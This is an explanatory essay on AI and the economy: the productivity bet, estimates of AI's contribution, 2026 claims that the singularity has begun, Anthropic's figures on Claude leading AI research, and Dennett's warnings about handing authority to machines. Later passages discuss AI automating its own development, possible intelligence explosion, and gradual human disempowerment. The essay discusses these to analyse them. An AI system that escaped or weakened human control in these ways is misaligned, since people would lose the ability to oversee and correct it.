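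Past growth is also a poor guide to future growth. EPI's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tests the assumption that growth over the next five years will match the last five. For nonfarm business, this assumption was wrong by an average of 0.86 percentage points a year. Gordon needs growth to fall by about 1.2 points, which is more than the average error but not unprecedented, especially since growth varies more over three years than over five. In August, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. The November revisions have since improved his position.

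### How much of the growth comes from AI

The wager doesn't require AI to cause the growth. Brynjolfsson would also win if productivity had risen because of video meetings or a change in who has a job. But for the wider question about machine intelligence, the cause of the growth matters more than its size.

Rock expects Brynjolfsson to win, but he attributes the recent productivity gains to the machine learning and deep learning of the 2010s. He considers generative AI still too new to affect the national statistics. If he is right, the figures are evidence that AI takes years to raise productivity, but we can learn little from them about the models of 2026.

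Changes in the workforce account for some of the rise. Tighter immigration policy has reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and temporary employment has fallen sharply. Both changes raise average output per hour, as the waiters' departure did. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) also stressed weak hiring and slow growth in the labour force. But one of them, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo, thought a lack of movement between jobs might be holding productivity down, because people who stay in their jobs don't find work that suits them better.

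AI companies' investment in data centres has a larger effect. Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses its computers, and employs few workers for the money spent. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. His estimate overstates their contribution because it doesn't subtract imported equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips, only $40 million adds to American output.

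Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tried to remove the effect of this investment and, according to Mint, found that the remaining productivity gains were close to zero. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a similar contrast, with labour productivity and TFP pointing in opposite directions. The two can diverge when firms buy a lot of equipment. For example, if output per hour grows 2.2%, capital per hour grows 6%, and capital's share of costs is one third, the extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of growth and TFP for only 0.2.

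AI still has something to do with the growth, since firms build the data centres to run it. But growth from construction lasts only while construction keeps increasing. To raise productivity for longer, the finished data centres have to help people do other work. Adjusting for investment is the best available check on whether they do, and by early 2026 they seemed to be helping hardly at all. Fed researchers quoted by Fortune say the start of a long boom is usually obvious only afterwards, so the near-zero result may not last.

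### Estimates from tasks and firms

Economists can also estimate AI's contribution from how much people use it. A survey by Alex Bick of the St Louis Fed and colleagues found that American workers used generative AI for 4.1% of their working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Other studies estimate the productivity gain from using AI at 15–30%. Multiplying the increase in use by that gain gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth in a year. Mint, which makes this calculation, considers the result almost certainly too high because it assumes that people spend all the time they save on equally useful work.

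Bank of America is more pessimistic. According to Fortune (2026), the bank estimates that AI can change about 20% of workplace tasks, but that only 23% of those are worth the cost of automating. Automating a task saves about 27% of its labour cost, and labour makes up about half of all costs. Multiplying these numbers gives a total gain of just over 0.6%, or 0.66% in the bank's more precise version. That is a one-time increase, and the bank expects slow adoption and reorganisation to reduce the effect to about 0.1% a year.

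The lowest well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, puts it at 0.06 points a year and compares it with an estimate of 0.7–1.2 points based on how people use Anthropic's AI models. Both methods find that AI affects tasks accounting for 18–20% of wages, but they differ on how much faster the tasks become. AI appears to make people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in laboratory experiments, and 9 to 12 times as fast in the usage data.

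The higher speeds may apply to an unusual set of tasks, because people choose to give an AI model the jobs it does well. Speed can't explain the whole difference between the estimates. Working 1.4 times as fast saves 29% of the time a task takes, and working ten times as fast saves 90%, which is only about three times as much. The estimates must also use different assumptions about how many of these tasks firms will automate.

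| Estimate | AI's contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 |
| Bank of America | 0.1 |
| Mint's calculation from hours of use | 0.25–0.5 |
| Anthropic usage data | 0.7–1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs, once firms have widely adopted AI | about 1.4 |

Goldman Sachs's figure comes from its forecast that widespread use of generative AI could raise productivity 15% over ten years. Annual productivity growth is now about 0.7 percentage points higher than in 2007–19. AI would account for less than a tenth of that increase by Acemoglu's estimate and all of it by the estimate based on Anthropic's usage data, so the two estimates can't both be right about the same years.

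The two years of productivity growth since Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024 do not test it. Productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but he forecast only AI's contribution to growth. A contribution of 0.06 points is also far too small to detect when BLS can revise a single quarter by more than a point. The calculation from hours of use gives a result four to eight times as high, which suggests his figure was too low, though that calculation probably overstates the gain. Wells (2026) records in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that Acemoglu based his doubts on the tasks that the models of 2024 were meant to do. The models of 2026 can do many more, so the estimate may become less accurate even if it was right at first.

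Experiments with individual workers often find large productivity gains from AI. Brynjolfsson's study of customer service agents found improvements of up to 34%, and consultants and professional writers have also become considerably more productive. Yet Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his colleagues found that nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The executives in their study used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. These findings are compatible, because if AI makes workers 20% more productive for one hour in twenty, the firm gains only about 1%, which a manager could easily miss.

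The managers' answers fit the early part of a J-curve, but they also fit Gordon's view that AI affects too little of what firms do. Economists could test the two explanations by following the firms that have spent most on reorganising around AI. If Brynjolfsson is right, these firms' productivity should start to grow faster than that of similar firms within a few years, and keep rising after they stop spending.

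### What a win would mean

If Brynjolfsson wins, productivity growth will have recovered from the slow 2010s. This would count against Gordon's forecast, but it wouldn't suggest that an intelligence explosion had started. Even 3% a year for the whole decade would only match the computer revival of 1995–2005. At that rate, output per hour would take about 23 years to double, whereas the whole economy would double in less than four years at Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity. For the 2020s to average even the computer era's 2.8%, productivity would have to grow about 4.1% a year from now until the end of 2029.

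The optimistic estimates of AI's contribution don't change this. Adding Goldman Sachs's 1.4 points to the 1.5% of 2007–19 gives 2.9% a year, again about the same as during the computer revival. An explosion would require the growth rate to keep rising, but annual growth has fallen since 2024 even though AI models have improved enormously. One of Nordhaus's other signs looks slightly stronger. Workers' share of output in nonfarm business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47% is still far below the 80% he used as a marker for capital's share.

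A win for Gordon would be equally weak evidence against a later explosion. It would show that the technologies in use before 2030 hadn't raised productivity much by then. The bet concerns how soon AI affects ordinary businesses, so Gordon could win it and an explosion could still start soon after 2030.

Other people have made a bet that does test for explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an agreement from August between a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill and another led by the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in the United States rises at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. They measure the rise from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, it breaks even on average if the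 chance of such growth is 20%, so someone could sensibly bet on explosive growth while thinking it probably won't happen.

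## The claim of 2026 that the singularity has begun

MacAskill and Moll have bet on whether explosive growth will arrive by 2033. In 2026, several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had already started. They used the word in different senses, most of which were weaker than the intelligence explosion Good described.

### Who said it, and what they meant

Elon Musk was the first to make the claim, writing on X in January that the world had entered the singularity and that 2026 was its year, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. The posts are too short to show which meaning of "singularity" he had in mind.

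Sam Altman agreed with him in July, telling the podcast *Relentless* that "We're now, like, in the singularity". *The Singularity Has Arrived*, an article in the Australian church magazine *Insights*, reports his argument that AI systems already amplify human intelligence and contribute to their own development, even if the change feels less dramatic than in science fiction. He is describing a feedback loop that still includes people. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so such a loop can run for a long time without an intelligence explosion. Sceptics in the same article reply that people still design, train and evaluate the models.

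*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, collects further declarations. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the fastest change is still ahead. Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

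The Collisons did support their claim with figures. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, Stripe's largest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data that found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

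These figures show that AI tools probably make it easier to start a business alone. They are much weaker evidence about total output. If a designer leaves an agency and serves the same clients from home with the help of AI, Stripe gains a customer and the country gains a firm, but the amount of design work done may not increase. Stripe's customers are also an unusual sample, because people who sell online tend to take up new software early.

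All these speakers have money at stake. Musk, Altman and Hassabis lead companies that sell AI, and customers or investors who believe the singularity has begun have a strong reason to spend. Stripe earns more when more businesses take payments. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who made the most detailed version of the claim, had a fortune of $15.5 billion in September, when he joined the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, according to a profile on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Anthropic filed for its stock market listing nine days after his lecture. They may still be right, and they see results that outsiders don't. But their agreement adds little support to the claim, which has to be judged on the evidence they cite.

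### Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Clark gave his lecture on 17 October to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) and wrote in the preface that the world is in "the early stages of the singularity". He describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, and says he is trying to be clear about his own culpability. Five months earlier, *Import AI 458* had carried a short story imagining what a good singularity might look like.

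Clark takes his definition of the singularity from Vinge. By Kahn's account, Clark means the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. He thinks the evidence appeared this year, when AI systems began to solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes the loop he expects, in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the better infrastructure supports more capable AI.

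Kahn's best example is mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that some mathematicians questioned the point of carrying on, while others expected to spend months or years working out what the proofs meant. Progress in mathematics may well have outrun human understanding for the moment. But a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and a computer can sometimes do the checking. A drug, by contrast, has to go through trials in people, which take years however quickly an AI system suggests it.

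Clark also imagined a billion virtual scientists joining the world's roughly ten million human researchers. That would multiply research effort about a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of research effort has brought about 0.3 doublings of productivity. At that rate, a billion virtual scientists would eventually make the economy about four times as productive, provided they could do every part of the research, including the laboratory work. Total factor productivity growing at 1% a year would take about 140 years to quadruple. The gains from the virtual scientists would then stop unless their number kept rising.

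So Clark is claiming a change in how science works, which he expects to lead to much faster progress. He isn't claiming that machines already design their own successors. When pressed in a public conversation in New York with the podcast Wisdom of Crowds, he named 2028 as the year that might happen. The two views are consistent only if "singularity" means something that begins before the intelligence explosion, which most writers thought would cause the singularity.

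Clark also does not claim that the outcome is inevitable. He asked the officials in Bangkok for "unusual and serious rules" and for international cooperation while there was still time, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). Such rules would be pointless if people could not change the outcome.

### What an output of $44 trillion would require

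Newspapers mostly reported Clark's statement in the lecture that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* quotes his condition that AI models spread into the economy in the coming year. Clark admitted that the number sounded outlandish.

Clark's $44 trillion figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads. The economists worked out three scenarios for the United States, and the figure belongs to the extreme one. They write that the scenarios "are not predictions", and they attach no probability to any of them.

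| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start of 2030 (trillions of dollars, 2025 prices) | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Average growth from mid-2026 (% a year) | about 2 | about 4 | about 10 |
| Growth in the final year (%) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
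| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Asianet Newsable gives current output as $30.77 trillion. To reach $44.4 trillion in four years, output would have to grow 9.6% a year. The economists project a similar rate, with output rising 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or 10.1% a year. Without AI, they expect growth of about 2% a year.

Even the extreme scenario falls short of what Nordhaus called an economic singularity. Growth reaches 15.4% in its final year, below his threshold of 20%, and capital's share of income reaches 55%, well below his marker of 80%. The scenario would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet.

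The extreme scenario requires the share of tasks done with AI to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years, from 1.4% to 30%. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can now help with about 14% of the work people do, and that people use it for about a tenth of that. In the scenario, AI could help with half of all work by 2030, and people would use it for 60% of that half. The scenario also requires that AI create no new tasks for office and professional workers, although new tasks replaced about half of those that machines took over in the United States between 1987 and 2017.

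The extra output also depends on the country's capital stock being 56% larger than it would have been without AI, and this larger stock contributes more than the rise in productivity does. If firms found capital much harder to add, output in 2030 would be 21% above its path without AI instead of 32%.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself. It reports that some economists who reviewed the work thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others objected that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress.

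That second objection matters because the model leaves out what Clark was describing. Korinek and colleagues say it cannot produce a singularity, since it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. In the model, physical tasks slow research and new ideas take a long time to accumulate. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.61% larger in the extreme scenario than it would have been without AI. Nearly all the extra output comes from machines doing office work that people do today.

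Clark told his audience that growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions. He may be right about the real economy, but his claim doesn't follow from the model. The economists think their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low, so a real explosion could bring more growth than they calculated. The $44 trillion figure assumes that AI takes over office work extremely fast, and it is not evidence that this is happening.

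### What Anthropic's automation figures measure

The first signs of machines improving themselves should appear inside the AI companies. In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude does. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is the fourth level on Anthropic's scale of automation, at which Claude carries out the work while people supervise it. This is much more than answering questions or completing a line of code, but it doesn't mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research programme.

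Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a weakness. A model might credit another model with too much of the work, or miss the ten minutes in which a researcher noticed that the whole approach was wrong. If the ratings were too high by the same proportion throughout, the true level would be lower but the steep rise would remain. If the rating standards drifted during the six months, part of the rise might not be real. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

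The rise is so large that it is hard to attribute all of it to the raters. But the share rose at least 26-fold in six months, and at that pace it would have passed 100% by the middle of November. Its growth therefore has to slow, though it is unclear whether that will happen at 40% or at 95%.

Even if the 26% figure is correct, the acceleration is smaller than it may seem. If a research project takes 100 days and Claude does 26 days of the work instantly, with no time lost to supervision, the project takes 74 days, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to remove 50 days. The gain could also be smaller than 1.35 times if some of Claude's work consists of extra tests and tidying that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

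This fits another of Anthropic's findings, that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. That finding can be consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, because METR thought AI accounted for much of the change but not all of it. For example, if additional staff and chips alone would have made progress 1.25 times as fast, AI would have to contribute only a factor of 1.6 to bring the total to two.

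Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, questions the claim in a September 2026 essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" He points to OpenAI's tests of its models on real research tasks and reads the results as flat. This is a stronger objection than slow economic growth, because a new model can take years to change how a hospital or a bank works, but its makers can use it the same day. If AI were rapidly getting better at AI research, tests like these should show it.

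Naam's evidence has limits too. If a test contains mostly easy or very hard tasks, models can improve a lot without their scores changing. One company's tests also can't show what is happening at another. His reading and Anthropic's index could both be right if Claude has taken over much routine work, such as running experiments that people have designed, while the hardest parts of research remain about as difficult for AI as before. In that case the index would soon begin to level off.

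The strongest warning from inside the field came in the same month and was more carefully worded. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark and others. They say that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and they urge governments to act. The paper treats the explosion as a possibility, yet Clark put his name to it less than three weeks before he told the IMF that the singularity had begun.

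Employees of two companies that compete to automate AI research helped write the paper, so commercial interest may again play a part. But Hinton and Bengio, who also helped write it, are better known for warning about AI than for selling it, and a call for governments to intervene is unlikely to attract customers. The paper is good evidence that experts with very different interests take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not that one is under way. It also doesn't seem to treat an explosion as inevitable, because then there would be no window for action to close.

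In November, Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also said the main change was still to come. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he forecasts that AI's abilities will probably start to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

### Fast progress in AI, ordinary growth in the economy

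AI can improve very quickly while national output grows at its usual pace, because AI's effect on output is the product of several quantities, including how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, and how much they gain when they do. If any of these is small, the effect on output stays small.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI takes part in 1.4% of tasks. If it makes those tasks 35% more productive, it saves about a quarter of the time they take, or less than 0.4% of the country's working time. Suppose AI became far more capable and could help with twice as much work, but people still used it for only a tenth of that work. The saving would still be only about 0.7%. Spread over two years, that is smaller than the usual revisions to the productivity statistics.

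Clark accepts this. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), he expects AI to become extremely good but to enter the economy more slowly than it improves. That is sensible, and it counts against the scenario he quoted in Bangkok a few weeks later, which requires people to go from using AI for 10% of what it can do to 60% in three and a half years.

Official statistics also miss some of what AI produces. When OpenAI gives away a proof of a famous conjecture, measured output hardly changes, even if the proof matters a great deal to mathematicians. If the proof later helps an engineer design a better chip, the chip will count, but perhaps not for twenty years. Scientific progress could therefore accelerate a great deal before the acceleration appeared in the figures Gordon and Nordhaus use.

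Like Brynjolfsson's J-curve, though, this explanation can excuse a lack of results indefinitely, so anyone making a claim about the singularity has to give a date by which some results should be visible.

### What each side should expect by 2028

Anthropic's economists told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two could show which of their scenarios the country is in. The earliest sign should be how much work people do with AI. Under their paper's assumptions, AI would take part in about 2% of all tasks by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Surveys of workers and firms could distinguish 2% from 7.5% fairly easily, but 2% from 4% would be harder.

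Output would follow soon afterwards. In the extreme scenario it grows about 20% between mid-2026 and the start of 2029, an average of more than 7% a year. Growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7%, in 1999. If growth in 2028 is still 2% or 3%, the economy will not be on course to reach $44 trillion by 2030. Someone who expects an explosion could still say that it was delayed or confined to the laboratories, but could no longer use Clark's number.

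People who think an explosion is close should expect Claude's share of the work inside the laboratories to rise well above 26%, and the research speedup from AI to pass a factor of two and keep growing. Naam should expect the share to level off as routine work runs out and people keep the tasks that require judgment. He should also expect OpenAI's results on real research tasks to stay about the same. Christiano's forecast and Clark's prediction of machines that design their successors both have deadlines of about the end of 2028.

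Clark's statement that the singularity has begun is harder to test, because something that has only begun can stay in its early stages indefinitely. But his definition suggests a check. If AI is speeding up science in general, the evidence should spread beyond mathematics to fields where people have to test ideas in the physical world. By 2028, laboratories with no stake in an AI company should have reproduced a growing number of AI-generated findings in biology, chemistry and physics, and should be reaching such results faster than before.

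## Daniel Dennett's warning about giving authority to machines

For more than ten years before his death in April 2024, Daniel Dennett warned that people were handing important decisions to machines that don't understand what they are deciding. He argued that this danger requires no further breakthroughs, and that talk of superintelligent machines distracts people from it.

### How sensible choices add up

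In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) compared the singularity to stories that spread because they are just plausible enough and have a thrilling ending. He wrote the essay for Edge, a website that had asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Most of it covers his own, less thrilling worry about giving authority to machines.

Dennett's argument starts with reasonable uses of machines. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper and almost never wrong, so it makes sense to use one for long sums. A navigation system tracks your location better than you can. Whenever a tool does a job more reliably than a person, it is sensible to use the tool, and Dennett saw no kind of work that was clearly exempt. He thought even hand-made law and science might survive only as niche products, like hand-knitted sweaters.

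If every profession makes this choice separately, machines end up settling most of the important questions, although nobody chose that outcome or even considered it. This would be no disaster if the machines were competent, so Dennett needed two more claims to reach his conclusion. The first is that people credit machines with more understanding than the machines have, so they ask too much of them and trust the answers. The second is that people who stop using a skill lose it, so eventually they can neither spot a machine's mistakes nor manage without it.

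Dennett's main example is a doctor with a diagnostic machine. He had in mind Watson, an IBM system that had beaten human champions at a television quiz. He argued that if Watson turned out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors would have a moral duty to use it, whether or not it could think, and a doctor who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit.

A hypothetical example shows why the duty is real and how the danger arises. Suppose a doctor working alone misdiagnoses 100 patients in 1,000 and the machine misdiagnoses 50, and that they make the same mistake about 30 of them. They then disagree about 90 patients, and the machine is right about 70 of those. A doctor who always defers to the machine makes 50 mistakes instead of 100. But the doctor's judgment still has value, because a doctor who could tell which disagreements the machine had got wrong would catch 20 of its mistakes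 and make only 30.

After ten years of deferring, the doctor may no longer be able to catch those 20. The hospital's records won't show the loss, since a doctor who always defers makes 50 mistakes with or without the skill. It shows only when the machine can't handle a new situation, such as a new disease or a fault in a scanner. The machine might then misdiagnose 300 patients in 1,000 without anyone in the hospital being able to tell.

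Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as people don't delude themselves about what the machines can do and somehow keep their own mental skills from wasting away. The hospital could meet the first condition by finding out which patients the machine diagnoses less reliably, and the second by having doctors regularly diagnose old cases without its help. Both would take time and money and do little to improve results in an ordinary year, so a hospital that needed to save money might well cut them first.

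The first condition is hard to meet for a reason Dennett developed in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017) describes his idea that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing made much the same discovery, that competence doesn't require comprehension. Natural selection produces good wings without understanding flight, and a computer adds without knowing what a number is. In people, though, the two usually go together. A doctor who can find a tumour on a chest scan will also notice if the scan is of a dog. So when people see a machine do a difficult task, they naturally expect it to manage easier ones too.

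### Possible, but not worth building

Dennett did not deny that superintelligence is possible. In a public debate with Chalmers, which Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he said that conscious machines are possible in principle because people are conscious and are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots". But he thought much the same of artificial minds as of a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which nobody will build because it would cost too much and serve little purpose. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, he argued. He estimated that Watson was less than one percent of the way to becoming an artificial one, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work that nobody yet knew how to do.

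Dennett was therefore making a forecast as well as setting a priority. In the last chapter of his 2017 book, which Maden (2024) quotes in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, he says the task is "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than enthusiasts claim. His case for the priority depends largely on this forecast. If dependence on machines is already here and superintelligence is centuries away, people should deal with dependence first. But if both could cause a catastrophe within ten years, Dennett would need another reason for putting dependence first.

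Maden compares AI with a tractor to show what is new about this dependence. A tractor replaces the farmer's muscles, but the farmer still has to understand ploughing. If a machine takes over the understanding as well, nobody can step in when it breaks.

Dennett wanted people to resist by treating AI as a tool. In the 2017 book he suggested ridiculing the cute voices and canned jokes that make software seem human, and requiring advertisements for the software to list all its known shortcomings, as drug advertisements list side effects. He thought developers who deliberately hid shortcomings should go to prison. In "What Can We Do?", his essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, he proposed licensing the people who operate powerful AI systems. Applicants would have to pass a kind of reversed Turing test by finding the system's weaknesses before they could use it.

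Dennett's slogan in the debate was that we want smart tools, not artificial colleagues. A colleague can share responsibility for a decision, but an AI system doesn't have at stake what a person does, because its owner can back it up and restore it. Dennett didn't think this settled every case. When someone in the audience suggested that AI might make better decisions than people do, he asked whether they would rather be tried for a terrible crime by a jury, a judge or an AI system. He said he had picked an example "on the knife's edge", since there is evidence that judges are all too human.

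### The exchange with Chalmers

Dennett and Chalmers had first argued about the singularity in print. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited commentaries on the 2010 article in which Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as three premises. Most of Dennett's ten-page commentary, *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), is not about the singularity. Awret (2012), who edited the issue, writes in its *Introduction* that Dennett set the subject aside and discussed why Chalmers holds his views on consciousness.

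Dennett called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it draws attention away from a much more serious threat (quoted in Goebel 2024, *Dualism (5)*). In 2012 he identified that threat as the internet. He asked how many governments, banks and hospitals had a plan for carrying on without it, and how oil companies would get fuel to their distributors. He thought the internet's engineers had built it well, but that it was still fragile and nobody could do without it.

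Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. The only concrete objection to his argument that he found in Dennett's commentary was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on people. He answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, and that the argument may work with other measures too. He concluded that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the premises.

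Chalmers had the better argument here, since an argument about what deserves attention can't show that a premise is false. Their 2019 debate was closer. Dennett began by saying that he agreed with almost everything Chalmers had said but would emphasize different points. Chalmers didn't expect superintelligence within fifty years. They disagreed about whether AI would stay a tool.

Chalmers discussed an analogy from Dennett's essay in *Possible Minds*, in which AI works like Google Maps, suggesting a route and leaving the driving to you. He called this a beautiful vision but doubted it was realistic. Tesla's cars once only displayed a route, and then the company added a button that made the car follow it. Armies might begin with AI that advises soldiers on targets, but in a serious war they would let the machine fire because it is faster. He had asked people at West Point, the American military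 academy, whether the army should try to prevent superintelligence. They said no, because they thought an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

This extends Dennett's own argument. He had said that each act of delegation is an offer you can't refuse. If a doctor can't sensibly refuse a better diagnosis, it is hard to see why a general or a fund manager would refuse a machine that also acts on its conclusions, once waiting for a person means losing. Dennett gave no reason why delegation should stop at advice. He conceded that if market pressure really does lead to autonomous AI, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". He feared that people would give machines more autonomy than they could handle.

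The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question that exposed another gap in Dennett's argument. Dennett seemed to divide AI into conscious beings and tools, and Russell asked about programs that pursue goals in the world very competently without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious. But then lacking consciousness doesn't ensure that such systems remain tools, and Dennett's reasons for thinking nobody would build a conscious machine don't apply to them.

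### Counterfeit people

Dennett gave his best-known warning in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett (2023) accused AI companies of immoral vandalism for creating fake people who can pass for real online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and human freedom. He wanted governments to outlaw making them and passing them on, much as they do with forged money. He also suggested hidden marks like those that stop copiers from reproducing banknotes.

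His reasons were political, since he thought democracy needs citizens who know what they are consenting to. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he warned that powerful people, companies and governments could use fake people to control everyone else's attention, and so their choices. He argued that a fake person can exploit fears that nobody can resist, and so lead real people to accept their own subjugation.

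Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist and noted how scathing it was about the AI community, which included many of Dennett's admirers. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that a project called DigiDan may have unsettled Dennett. The philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague had trained a language model on his writings. When experts on his work saw his real answer to a philosophical question alongside four from the model, they picked the real one only about half the time.

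Dennett's warning about counterfeit people doesn't depend on whether philosophical zombies are possible. These are imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but have no experience. Dennett spent much of his career arguing against them, because in his view nothing could be missing from a being that was the same in every observable way. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* points out how oddly this fits with his treatment of language models, and a critic might say he had no right to call them "counterfeit". But a chatbot that imitates your daughter on the phone is not your daughter, whatever it does or doesn't feel, and the harm comes from your believing that it is.

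The 2023 essay also developed ideas from Dennett's earlier work. In the 2019 debate he regretted that Turing's test had rewarded machines for fooling people, and described how easily people are fooled. He had worked with the makers of Cog, a robot at MIT that he said was nowhere near conscious. When one of his teaching assistants shook its arm, which the engineers had clamped to a bench, she screamed that it was alive. Dennett had also worried about truth before the essay, telling Carole Cadwalladr of the *Observer* in February 2017 that the real danger was that people had lost respect for truth and facts.

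In 2015 Dennett saw the harm as an accident, with sensible people slowly giving up control to machines that were bad at using it. By 2023 he thought some people were doing the harm on purpose, with machines that were very good at imitating people, and the danger seemed to him far more urgent. His opinion of the singularity didn't change. The Spectator Australia's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024) reports that he answered the idea of a conscious AI taking over the world with "Yawn!", and then raised the possibility that the interviewer was talking to a fake Dennett.

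### Whether the two dangers compete

Dennett's claim that the singularity is a distraction depends on how people divide their attention, which he never tried to measure. Chalmers is right that a large world can study several dangers at once. But a legislature that passes one law on AI in five years has to choose what to include, and might cover superintelligence and leave out AI in hospitals. Fear of superintelligence could instead make politicians pay attention to AI for the first time, and they might then regulate diagnostic machines as well. Dennett offered no evidence that the distraction would outweigh this benefit.

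The dangers may also be connected, because people who depend on machines are badly placed to keep control of more powerful ones. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that governments, companies and cultures serve people largely because they need them. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines do most of the work and their owners pay most of the tax, that reason weakens, and citizens have little bargaining power when they threaten to strike. The changes reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people.

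Like Dennett, Kulveit and his colleagues describe a loss of control that happens through many small decisions, without any machine plotting to take over. But Dennett feared that the machines would do the work badly, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* people lose their influence because the machines do it well. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would be much harder to stop in a society that had already come to rely on machines in this way, because fewer people would have the skill to see it coming or the power to intervene.

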